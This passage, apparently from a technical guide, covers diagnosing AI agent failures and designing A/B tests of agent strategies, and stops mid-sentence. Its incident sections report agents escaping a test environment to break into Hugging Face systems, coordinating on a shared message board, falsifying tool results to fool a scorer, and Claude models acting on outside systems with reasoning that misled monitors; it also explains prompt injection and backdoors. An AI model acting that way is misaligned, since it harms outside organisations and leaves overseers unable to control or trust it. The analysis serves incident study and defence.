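The researchers then asked language models to do the same job in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the exact step. For the five-agent system, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't reliable enough for practical use either. Newer models may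 do better, but a company should test them on its own failures before trusting them.

Checking a guess about which step was faulty is easier than coming up with one. The company can correct the suspected step, let the agents continue from there, and see whether the task succeeds. Because agents behave differently from run to run, it should do this several times, and also rerun the task from the same point without the correction. If 18 of 20 corrected runs succeed and only 6 of 20 uncorrected ones do, the step matters. If both succeed about equally often, the original failure was probably due to chance or a different step.

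## Telling bugs, attacks and emergent behaviour apart

Correcting a step can show where a run went wrong, but not why the agent took that step. Suppose the support agent starts granting refunds that company policy forbids. The cause could be a bug, meaning a mistake in the software or its settings, such as a prompt edit that cuts off half the refund policy. It could be an attack, meaning deliberate interference, such as hidden instructions on a web page for AI agents to approve refunds. Or it could be emergent behaviour. For example, a model rewarded in training for satisfying customers may break rules whenever a customer complains.

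The remedy depends on whether the cause is a bug, an attack or emergent behaviour. An engineer can undo a faulty prompt edit, but an attacker who loses one web page can use another, and emergent behaviour can return under a new prompt. Rao and colleagues separate monitoring whether a system works from monitoring whether it is secure. If a company gives these jobs to different teams, each team may test only for the causes it usually handles.

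The explanations can also combine. A misconfigured network boundary is a bug, but it does no harm until an agent crosses it, and an agent that tends to look for ways around a task can't reach outside systems while the boundary holds. When an incident requires both, neither is the only cause, just as neither of the two prompt edits in the earlier example did much damage alone. The company has to fix both, because another agent may find another gap.

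Diagnosis also depends on where an attack is located. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or document that a language model treats as an instruction, so removing the text removes the attack. Poisoned data is material an attacker has planted in a document store or training set. A backdoor is a response trained into the weights that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Poisoned training data can create a backdoor, which then remains in the model whatever harness it runs in.

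### What the records can show

| Evidence | Bug | Attack | Emergent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts just after a release | Common | Uncommon, unless the release let in new outside content | Possible, if the release changed the model or gave it more time or tools |
| Concentrated in a few accounts or source documents | Uncommon, unless an odd document breaks the software | Common | Uncommon |
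| Needs a particular trigger | Sometimes, such as a malformed date | Common with injections and backdoors | Usually depends on a situation, such as an impossible task, more than on exact words |
| Persists on a clean build with the same weights | Unlikely if the fault is in the old build | Likely if the content or weights carry the attack | Likely |
| Grows with task length or number of agents | Sometimes, as with memory faults | Sometimes, if agents pass on injected text | Common |

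The share of anomalous runs that read a particular source means little unless it is compared with the share among all runs. If 60% of all runs read a courier's website, about 24 of 40 anomalous runs would read it by chance. If only 2% of all runs read it but all 40 anomalous runs did, that is strong evidence that the site matters. The cause could still be a bug rather than an attack, for example if the site's layout breaks the agent's page reader.

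### Updating the odds

Suppose the forbidden refunds don't follow a release and appear only in runs that read the courier's website. Based on past incidents, the company had estimated a 90% probability of a bug, 4% of an attack and 6% of emergent behaviour (all numbers are illustrative). Bayes' rule multiplies each of these prior probabilities by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%.

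| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 28% |
| Attack | 4% | 50% | 2.0% | 63% |
| Emergent behaviour | 6% | 5% | 0.3% | 9% |

An attack is now the most likely explanation, although it started as the least likely. But there is still more than a one in three chance that the cause is something else, so the company should keep investigating.

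The 1% is the weakest estimate, because a page-reading bug could easily produce the same pattern if the courier has just redesigned its site. Raising it to 5% changes the posteriors to 66% for a bug, 29% for an attack and 4% for emergent behaviour. It is therefore worth trying a range of estimates, and writing them down before anyone favours an explanation. The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true, so any plausible combination needs its own row.

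### Six tests, in order

1. Preserve the logs. Save the task logs, the account identifiers and the web page exactly as the agent received it, before anyone restarts the system. This rules out nothing by itself, but the later tests depend on it. The company should also make sure that it can still run the same model.
2. Reproduce the anomaly on the saved tasks and content. If it recurs at the old rate, a passing fault on one server is unlikely. If it doesn't recur, there may have been too few reruns. An anomaly that affects 2% of runs will be absent from 20 reruns about two times in three, and it takes about 150 for a 95% chance of seeing it.
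3. Restore the old harness with the same weights. If the anomaly disappears, a change to the harness was necessary. That change could be an ordinary bug, a component that an attacker has altered, or a new tool that gave an existing tendency its first opportunity. If the anomaly persists, the recent changes aren't necessary, but an older bug, outside content and the weights all remain possible.
4. Remove untrusted content by replacing the page with neutral text, and clear the agent's memory, where an earlier page may have left instructions. If the anomaly persists, an injection from that page can't explain it, but a backdoor with another trigger still could. If it disappears, the page was necessary, which fits both an injection and a page-reading bug.
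5. Swap the weights by running another model on the same content in the same harness. If the anomaly disappears, something about the first model was necessary, such as a backdoor, a tendency from training or a weakness to injected instructions. If it persists, a backdoor found only in the first model can't explain it. A harness bug, an injection that works on many models and a tendency common to both remain. The second model should come from another developer, because related models may share training data.
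6. Vary the incentive. Tell the agent that customer ratings no longer count, for example, or give it a permitted way to abandon an impossible task. Most bugs wouldn't respond to either change, so if the refunds stop, the behaviour probably depends on a goal, which could come from training or from an attacker's text. If they continue, a bug or a fixed trigger becomes more likely, but the company may also have guessed the wrong goal.

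The company can make the fourth test more precise by keeping the courier's page layout and deleting only the sentences addressed to AI agents. Suppose the forbidden refunds then stop. If that result has a probability of 10% under a bug, 90% under an attack and 20% under emergent behaviour, the posteriors move from 28%, 63% and 9% to about 5%, 92% and 3%.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The agents ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and most of them used a research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its products or its customers' data.

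The July break-in was an attack from Hugging Face's perspective, but OpenAI, which had set the agents' tasks, also needed to know why the agents had gone so far beyond them. Its technical report traces the behaviour to May, when training tasks accidentally depended on files that the agents couldn't reach, and agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software service. The report describes the break-in as a by-product of attempts to solve the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. These descriptions are compatible, since an agent can pursue a passing score in ways that defeat the purpose of the test.

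OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. Two staff from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, also spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

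To check whether their data were complete, METR's investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. This is also evidence against outside manipulation, because an outsider steering the agents through the board would have left messages that matched no transcript. However, a sample of 100 can't exclude a handful of such messages.

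The agents' motive was harder to establish. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Its AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged each agent with one or more motives. They tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. As the primary motive, they chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not check these tags in detail, and it says the two motives were often hard to separate.

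The agents' earlier conduct is better evidence than the tags. They had already worked out how to generate the secret strings that the test asked for, so many of them would have had little use for stolen answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and inferred that the scorer would reject any string obtained in an unintended way. METR understands that OpenAI's version did not check for this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

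A flaw in the test contributed to the incident. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the intended route, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been assigned one of these. Agents were also influenced by what others did. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The incident therefore combined faulty tasks and weak boundaries with emergent behaviour.

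METR could not run most of the six tests because OpenAI had locked away the main research model after the incident. METR could not, for example, give the model a solvable task or hide the message board from it to see whether its behaviour changed. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI reported that the research agents had trained while an unintended message board was available, and an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Either could help explain why the agents cooperated so readily, but neither has been tested as a cause. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months.

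About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had falsified in small experiments aimed at fooling the scorer. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and the same model ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The evidence that the agents wanted a passing score is strong. It is plausible, but less certain, that most of them wanted information about the scorer more than they wanted answers.

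### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. These runs were also tests without the usual product safeguards, and no customer helped run them. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

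The models often described the real internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning, so Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September because the judgment had relied on Claude's stated beliefs. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

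Anthropic still believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But misconfiguration can't fully explain such conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Unlike METR, Anthropic could rerun the models involved. It edited the transcripts at chosen points and let the models continue from there.

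| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Runs that acknowledged it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% still acted outside the test environment |
| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the system was on the public internet | No run continued by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it which systems were in scope | 90% stopped if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier |
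| Internal research model | Replaced a real company's name with a fictitious one | Runs in which it backed off fell from 5.5% to none |
| Internal research model | Offered a way to end a broken task without penalty | Every run ended within four turns of finding that the target had shut down |

The first result is hard to explain as an honest mistake. If a false belief that the environment was simulated had been the only cause, evidence against that belief should have reduced the harmful actions. The last result, from an incentive test, suggests that the research model kept going partly because it had no permitted way to stop. The 5.5% shows why one transcript is a poor guide to a model's character. In the original run, this model stopped after recognising a real company, and Anthropic cited its stopping in July as an encouraging sign.

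These experiments are limited because another Claude model simulated some of the tool results, and because each rerun began with the earlier misconduct already in the transcript, which may have encouraged more. Anthropic looked for a cause in training but found no single one. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, which matters because Anthropic did both the July and September analyses itself.

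### Why stated reasoning is weak evidence of motive

A model's written reasoning may omit or misdescribe what led to an action. Anthropic tested this by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from an incident involving the model, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but its reasoning explained them away over a long task. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

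Questioning the model afterwards doesn't conclusively identify the cause, because its answers depend on how the question is put. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the reply as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

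Tools that interpret a model's internal activity gave weak hints that the model had doubts it didn't state. In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. But that tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Stated reasoning is best used to suggest which experiment to run next.

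A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried new monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated, though they caught the other incidents. A company whose support agent issues refunds should therefore check each refund against its policy and the order record, however convincing the agent's explanation is.

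Experiments can mislead because a model may respond to signs that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. A model may behave well because it detects a test, or do harm because it mistakes real systems for part of one. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was, so the 30% figure can't be used to estimate how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

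The support company could face the same problem when it replays tasks with invented customers and orders. If forbidden refunds occur in 2% of live runs but in none of 300 replays, the difference is unlikely to be chance, which would produce it in only about one in 430 such sets of replays. The replay may lack the trigger, or the model may be reacting to the invented records. Replacing them with anonymised real ones would help show which.

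## Designing an A/B test of agent strategies

Suppose the support company has found out why its agent grants forbidden refunds and has built a new version that should fix the problem. Before replacing the old version, the company needs to know whether the new one is at least as good at everything else. It can run an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users or tasks to two versions running at the same time. Each version is an agent strategy, meaning a complete configuration of model, prompt, tools, memory and effort budget.

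### Why both strategies should run at once

If the company released the new strategy and compared this week with last week, a change in the mix of requests could make a better strategy look worse. Suppose the new strategy raises success by 2 percentage points on every type of request, but in the same week the mix of simple, medium and hard requests moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30. The old strategy would have fallen from 80% to 76.5%, so the new one scores 78.5%, which looks like a 1.5-point drop from last week.

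Even in ordinary weeks, the agent's true success rate varies with a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, so the difference between two such weeks has a standard deviation of 0.95 × √2, or about 1.3 points. In an A/B test, harder requests and provider changes affect both arms (the groups that receive each strategy), so their effects largely cancel. Random assignment also ensures that customers in the two arms differ only by chance, which would not be true if they chose their own version.

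### What differs between the arms

If two strategies differ in several ways, an A/B test shows which one works better but not which difference is responsible. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial in which Javo, a company that sells an AI sales agent, randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to see no agent, Javo's agent, or an agent built on GPT-5.2. Both agents had the same chat window, greeting, tools, prompt template, output filter and time limit, so only the model differed. Among visitors who sent a message, the conversion rate was 21.6% higher with Javo's model than with GPT-5.2.

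Javo ran this trial itself, in software it designed, and a different prompt might have suited GPT-5.2 better. A company choosing a product should give each model its best prompt and compare complete strategies. Changing one part at a time is better for finding out why a strategy works.

### What to assign at random

| Unit | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Gives the most units | One customer can meet both strategies |
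| Session | The strategy stays the same throughout a conversation | A bad session can affect how the customer behaves in the next |
| User | Each customer always meets the same strategy | One user's tasks resemble each other, so the test needs more of them |
| Organisation | Colleagues who share documents and settings get the same strategy | There may be very few units |

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) tested models, planning displays and memory settings in OpenHands, a coding agent. They randomly assigned a version to each conversation, so a user could rate one version after getting used to another.

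Tannenbaum assigned by visitor instead. The software hashed each visitor's identifier together with a text string unique to the website and used the resulting number to choose the arm. The same input always gives the same number, so returning visitors stayed in their arm. Assigning by user is a sensible default for the support agent too, particularly if it remembers earlier conversations.

### How many tasks the test needs

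Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 2,940 independent tasks per arm, as calculated earlier. If each user sends m tasks and the correlation between outcomes for the same user is ρ, that number has to be multiplied by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

With 10 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, the test needs about 5,600 tasks per arm. Checking all 11,200 tasks by hand would take the support company nearly four weeks. It could instead check one random task from each of 2,940 users per arm, which takes about half as many checks but requires more users. If some users send more tasks than others, the company should give the heavier users' results more weight when it estimates success per task.

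Assigning whole organisations to each arm can make the test impossible. Suppose a company has 50 client organisations, 25 in each arm, and a correlation of 0.02 between tasks from the same organisation. However long the test runs, each arm can provide no more information than 25 / 0.02 = 1,250 independent tasks. If organisations' earlier and current success rates have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier rates removes 64% of the variance between organisations and raises this limit to about 3,500. Tannenbaum collected two months of data before the trial for a similar adjustment.

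Replaying the same tasks under both strategies is much more efficient. If the outcomes differ on a share d of tasks and the difference to detect is δ, the number of pairs needed is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ² = 7.84 × (0.15 − 0.03²) / 0.03² ≈ 1,300

That is 2,600 runs in total, compared with 5,880 for two separate samples.

Detecting rare harms takes far larger samples. If 10,000 independent runs produce no harmful event, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the chance of seeing no harmful event is (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 20,000 tasks a week, that rate would mean six harmful events a week. Detecting an increase from 1 to 2 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 tasks per arm, or nearly half a year of the company's traffic. It is more practical to limit such harms with fixed rules, such as a cap on refunds, and to test the agent on tasks designed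 to provoke them.

### The main outcome, cost and safety

The company should choose one main outcome before the test, because testing many outcomes, like tracking many segments, raises the chance of a false alarm. It should count everyone assigned to each arm. In the comparison with no agent, Tannenbaum measured revenue per visitor and included visitors who never opened the chat. Refunds and cancellations up to 30 days after the trial were subtracted. Revenue per visitor rose 10.0%, with a 95% interval of 5.1% to 14.9%.

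Counting only people who use a feature can bias the comparison if the strategy affects who uses it. The same trial compared Javo with human sales staff only among visitors who engaged with the chat. The human arm used each site's ordinary chat window, so the two arms may have attracted different kinds of visitor. The comparison with GPT-5.2 is less prone to this bias, because visitors sent their first message before either model had replied.

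Cost and safety limits need thresholds too. Suppose the new support strategy costs 30% less and the company would accept a 1-point fall in success. The company should adopt the strategy only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in success lies above −1 point. Finding no significant fall isn't enough, because a small test would rarely detect one. If both strategies are equally good, this non-inferiority test needs about 25,000 tasks per arm for 80% power. With a 3-point margin, it needs about 2,800.

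User ratings are an easy outcome to measure, but few users give them. On a platform with 15,000 users, Chen and colleagues collected ratings for about 5% of sessions. They trained a model to predict the missing ratings and combined the predictions with the real ratings using prediction-powered inference. They report that this made confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average.

That gain is hard to reconcile with the predictions' correlation of only 0.29 with the real ratings. Such predictions can reduce the variance by at most 0.29², or about 8%, which narrows an interval by about 4%. Narrowing it by 40% would require a correlation of about 0.8. The intervals may be narrower for another reason, for example because the prediction model was trained on some of the same ratings. The 40% figure is therefore not a sound basis for planning a smaller test.

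### Duration and stopping rule

A test should run for a whole number of weeks and last long enough for customers to get used to the change. Chen and colleagues ran each comparison for two to three weeks, and Javo's trial lasted five months.

A reasonable stopping rule is to monitor safety every day with a sequential test that can stop the trial early, but to test for improvement only once, on a date fixed in advance. If the outcome takes 30 days to verify, the company must wait 30 days after the last assignment before making the final comparison.

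### Replay, shadow runs and canary releases

Cheaper stages should come before the live test, since each can reveal faults without exposing many customers to them.

Offline replay runs both strategies on stored tasks. It can reveal that the new strategy fails on known problems and estimate the difference between the strategies on tasks that need no further customer input, but not how customers will react. In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching task types. The correlation between benchmark and rating differences was 0.66 for an earlier pair of models and −0.18 for this one. With only seven data points, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the study shows that benchmarks can mislead but not how often.

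In a shadow run, the new strategy receives copies of live requests, but customers never see its replies. The company can measure cost, speed and errors on current traffic, and how often the two strategies give different first replies. As with replay, the company must block tools that change real records. A shadow run can't measure whether the new strategy would have solved a customer's problem, because the customer is talking to the old one.

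A canary release gives the new strategy a small share of live traffic. One per cent of the support agent's traffic is about 29 tasks a day. If the success rate fell to 60%, about 17 of these would succeed instead of 23, which the company would probably notice. A week at 5% provides 1,000 tasks, enough to detect a fall of about 3.6 percentage points with 80% power if the company scores them all and knows the old strategy's current success rate precisely. Customers should be chosen at random even for a canary release, so that the comparison is fair.

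### What simulated users can replace

If the new agent asks a question that the old agent never asked, stored conversations contain no customer reply to it, so developers often have a language model play the customer instead.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, giving all their details at once and rarely objecting to mistakes, which inflated the agent's success rate. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

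In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the customer simulator, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks that the agent completed 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. On tasks that it had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time with people, though some of that gap would appear even in a second simulation because the tasks were picked for their bad results. The simulators were a particularly poor match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

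Inflated success rates distort the comparison mainly when one strategy's rate is inflated more than the other's. For example, if the new support agent's main improvement is that it asks for missing order numbers, simulated customers who always supply the number would hide that improvement.

Some researchers go further and simulate the whole A/B test. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) used 417 real tests from the website Upworthy, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that was not. Questions reduced the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's predictions of each headline's click rate implied a reduction of 0.045 points, or 39% of the human effect.

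Persson and colleagues then used real click rates from other tests to correct the predictions. Their best estimate was 0.079 points, or 68% of the human effect. Their conclusion that calibration "closes the gap" is generous, although the remaining 32% was within sampling error.

The correction assumes that the type of headline provides no further information about clicks once the model's prediction and the headline's other measured features are known. It also assumes that the relationship between predictions and clicks is the same in the new test as in the old ones. Persson and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this for a genuinely new change without human results. They recommend a human pilot, which should be larger when a wrong release would have serious consequences or the change is unlike earlier ones.

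Three other studies tested whether a language model can predict the winner of an A/B test. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) and *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Perelli and colleagues, 2026), both from Amazon, gave models profiles of shoppers and asked how the shoppers would respond to marketing designs. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), a report from the vendor Squoosh, had Gemini 3 Flash compare screenshots of web pages.

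| Study | Result | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hut and Masoero | Right direction in 70% of 67 tests | Always predicting an improvement gives 57%, and two runs of the same real test would agree about 69% of the time |
| Benomar and colleagues | Right direction in 75% of 20 click tests and 80% of 20 subscription tests | They excluded tests with unclear results and chose the best of four question formats on the same 40 tests |
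| Dooskin | Kappa of 0.14 on 330 tests and 0.11 on those with significant results | Zero is what chance would produce; always choosing the new page would be right about 76% of the time |

An accuracy of 70% to 80% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and Hut and Masoero do not regard their 70% as clear evidence of skill. Their simulator also greatly exaggerated effect sizes. Calibration on 16 of the tests cut its squared error by a factor of about 77, but since the real effects were small, much of that gain could come from moving every prediction closer to zero. Dooskin found more skill in predictions where repeated votes mostly agreed, but a follow-up with 33 unanimous predictions did not confirm this.

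Showing each simulated customer both versions was more clearly useful. It cut Hut and Masoero's standard errors by a factor of about 2.4, which would otherwise take nearly six times as many simulated customers. The support company can use simulation to find crashes and discard very bad strategies cheaply, but not to establish that a 3-point gain is real.

### When one arm affects the other

An A/B test assumes that one customer's outcome doesn't depend on which strategy other customers receive. Agents that share resources can violate this assumption, a problem statisticians call interference.

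Suppose both support strategies can offer replacements from the same stock of 100 items. The new strategy offers them sooner, so its customers get 70 and the old strategy's customers get 30. The new strategy looks much better in the test, but interference between the groups exaggerates its benefit, because customers would still receive only 100 items after a full release.

Interference can also hide a difference. If the new strategy makes three times as many database requests and exceeds a shared rate limit, lookups will fail in both arms. The arms may then look equally good even though the new strategy has made both worse. A difference can also be hidden if the old agent reads useful notes that the new one wrote to shared memory, or if one strategy returns answers that the other cached.

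The simplest remedy is to isolate the arms by giving each its own memory, cache and share of the rate limit. Stock is harder to divide, so the company could use cluster assignment, giving every customer served by the same warehouse the same strategy. The number of warehouses then limits the test's precision, just as the number of organisations did.

If all users share one resource, the company can switch between strategies in blocks of time. For example, it could divide four weeks into 112 six-hour blocks and assign strategies to them at random, giving each strategy the same number of blocks at each time of day. It should exclude results from the start of each block, when the previous strategy may still have an effect, and treat each block as one independent unit in the analysis. This design suits short tasks better than conversations that last several days.

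### A/A tests and several experiments at once

In an A/A test, both arms receive the same strategy, so any difference comes from chance or a fault in the experiment. At the 5% level, about 5% of such tests should show a significant difference. The company can check this by randomly dividing old data into two arms 1,000 times and counting the significant differences. With 10 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1 between tasks from the same user, an analysis that wrongly treats every task as independent would find a significant difference about 16% of the time.

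A live A/A test also checks assignment and logging, including whether each arm receives its intended share of users. Before Javo's trial, Tannenbaum ran such a test on all 100 websites, and 98 passed. If the threshold was 5%, about five websites would be expected to fail by chance, so two failures are no cause for alarm.

The company can also run several experiments on the same customers by adding a text string unique to each experiment to the customer's identifier before hashing it. Each arm of one experiment then contains a similar mix of customers from every arm of the others. This works well unless the changes interact, as the two prompt edits in the earlier ablation example did.

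A factorial design tests such combinations deliberately. With two edits, there are four groups: neither edit, only the first, only the second, and both. Every customer contributes to the estimate of each edit's average effect, so testing both edits takes about 5,900 independent tasks, rather than the 11,800 needed for two separate experiments.

Detecting an interaction between two changes takes more data than detecting their separate effects. In the ablation example, performance with both edits was 5 points lower than their separate effects would predict. Detecting that interaction with 80% power takes about 2,130 tasks in each group, or 8,500 in total. If the company expects two changes to conflict and doesn't plan to release them together, it should test them on separate customers.

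### When to shift traffic towards the better strategy

A bandit algorithm shifts traffic during the test toward strategies that seem to be doing well. This is useful when there are many strategies, results arrive quickly and each failure does serious harm. If nine of ten new prompts are poor, a bandit can soon reduce the number of customers who receive them.

Bandits make it harder to measure the difference between two strategies. A 90/10 split needs about 2.8 times as many tasks as an equal split for the same precision. Changes over time can also bias a simple comparison. Suppose two equally good strategies each handle 10,000 tasks in the first week and succeed on 80%. In the second week, requests become harder and both succeed on 76.5%, but the bandit happens to send 18,000 tasks to the new strategy and 2,000 to the old. The overall success rates are then

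new: (10,000 × 80% + 18,000 × 76.5%) / 28,000 = 77.8%

old: (10,000 × 80% + 2,000 × 76.5%) / 12,000 = 79.4%

The new strategy seems 1.7 points worse only because it handled more of the hard week. The company can correct this by comparing the strategies within each week, or by weighting results by the recorded probability of assignment. Keeping a fixed share of traffic equally divided throughout also helps. For a decision between two strategies, an ordinary equal split is usually better.

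### Live tests of strategies written by an agent

AI agents can also write the strategies to be tested. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a short-video shopping service at Kuaishou, a Chinese technology company. The agent searches records of past experiments, proposes a strategy for recommending products, reads the results of its live test and proposes the next one. People can block a strategy that poses a risk to the system, but they don't edit it.

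The agent produced five strategies in eight days. Each ran on 10% of traffic against a control group of the same size. The value of goods sold, the main outcome, rose by 1.1% with the first strategy and 4.8% with the fifth (interval 2.4% to 7.3%). If that is a 95% interval, the fifth strategy's gain is nearly four standard errors from zero. Picking the best of five strategies is therefore unlikely to explain the gain by itself, though it may exaggerate the gain's size.

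The other claims are weaker. Jiang and colleagues report gains on all four guardrail metrics, which track possible harm elsewhere on the platform, but all four intervals include zero, so the test found neither clear harm nor clear benefit. They also report that the agent beat human experts, whose final strategy raised sales by 2.7% after 14 days. However, the two strategies were tested against separate controls, and the 2.2-point gap between their results is about 1.1 standard errors. None of the agent's tests lasted more than two days. A fairer test would randomly assign new users to the agent's strategy, the experts' strategy or a control, and run for at least a full week.

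*AgenticRecTune* (2026) describes a similar system whose agent also chooses the traffic share, groups and duration of each test. A person must review the plan before the test begins, which is a good time to set the main outcome, safety limits and stopping rule. Setting these in advance matters more as the agent tries more strategies. At the usual 5% level, about one in 40 strategies with no effect will show a significant improvement, so a promising result needs a second test on new users.

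## Interpreting the result of an A/B test

The difference between two arms measures the effect of a strategy only if the arms are still comparable when the test ends. Random assignment makes them comparable at the start, but crashes, lost logs and faulty filters can remove more tasks from one arm than from the other. The company should check for this before it looks at the success rates, because people search less carefully for faults in a result they like.

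### Checking for missing tasks

Suppose the support company randomly assigns 10,000 tasks to each of two strategies. The software logs all 10,000 results from arm A but only 9,500 from arm B, because B's agent sometimes crashes and the software doesn't log crashed tasks. Among the logged tasks, A succeeds on 80% and B on 82%, a 2-point gain that is about 3.6 standard errors from zero. But if crashed tasks count as failures, B succeeded on only 7,790 of its 10,000 tasks, or 77.9%. That makes B 2.1 points worse than A, a difference that is also about 3.6 standard errors from zero.

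A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and recorded sizes of the arms that is too large to be due to chance. An analyst who sees only the logs can detect it with a chi-square test. With an equal split, the expected count is 9,750 in each arm:

X² = (10,000 − 9,750)² / 9,750 + (9,500 − 9,750)² / 9,750 ≈ 12.8

Chance would produce a value this large only about 3 times in 10,000 (p ≈ 0.0003). Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a platform that hides the results of any test with a p-value below 0.0005 on this check, so it would hide the results of this one. The p-value depends on the size of the counts as well as their ratio. Counts of 100 and 95 have the same ratio, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 72% of the time. For daily checks, the company needs a version that stays valid when repeated, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid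 Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020).

The analyst should count the units the company assigned to each group. If it assigned users, a better strategy may change how many tasks each user sends, so unequal task counts between the groups don't necessarily mean the test is faulty.

Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its A/B tests. The missing users are often the ones the change affected most. When MSN, Microsoft's news site, increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, some users engaged so much that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them, which made engagement seem to fall. After the team fixed this, the test showed a significant gain.

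To find the cause, the company can repeat the check within each segment, since a fault may affect only one browser or type of request. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) also recommends comparing counts at each step from assignment to when the user encounters the change. The company should also check that nobody has selected the tasks based on something the strategy influences, such as whether the agent offered a replacement.

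If the company can identify the 500 crashes, it can count them as failures and keep the result. If it can't find out what happened to those tasks, B's true success rate could be anywhere from 77.9% to 82.9%, so the company has to fix the logging and rerun the test. Equal counts don't prove that the comparison is valid, because the arms may have lost similar numbers of tasks for different reasons.

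### Effect, cost and safety limits

Suppose another test passes this check. The company has scored one task from each of 2,750 customers per arm. The old strategy succeeded on 2,178 of them (79.2%) and the new one on 2,244 (81.6%). The gain is 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of

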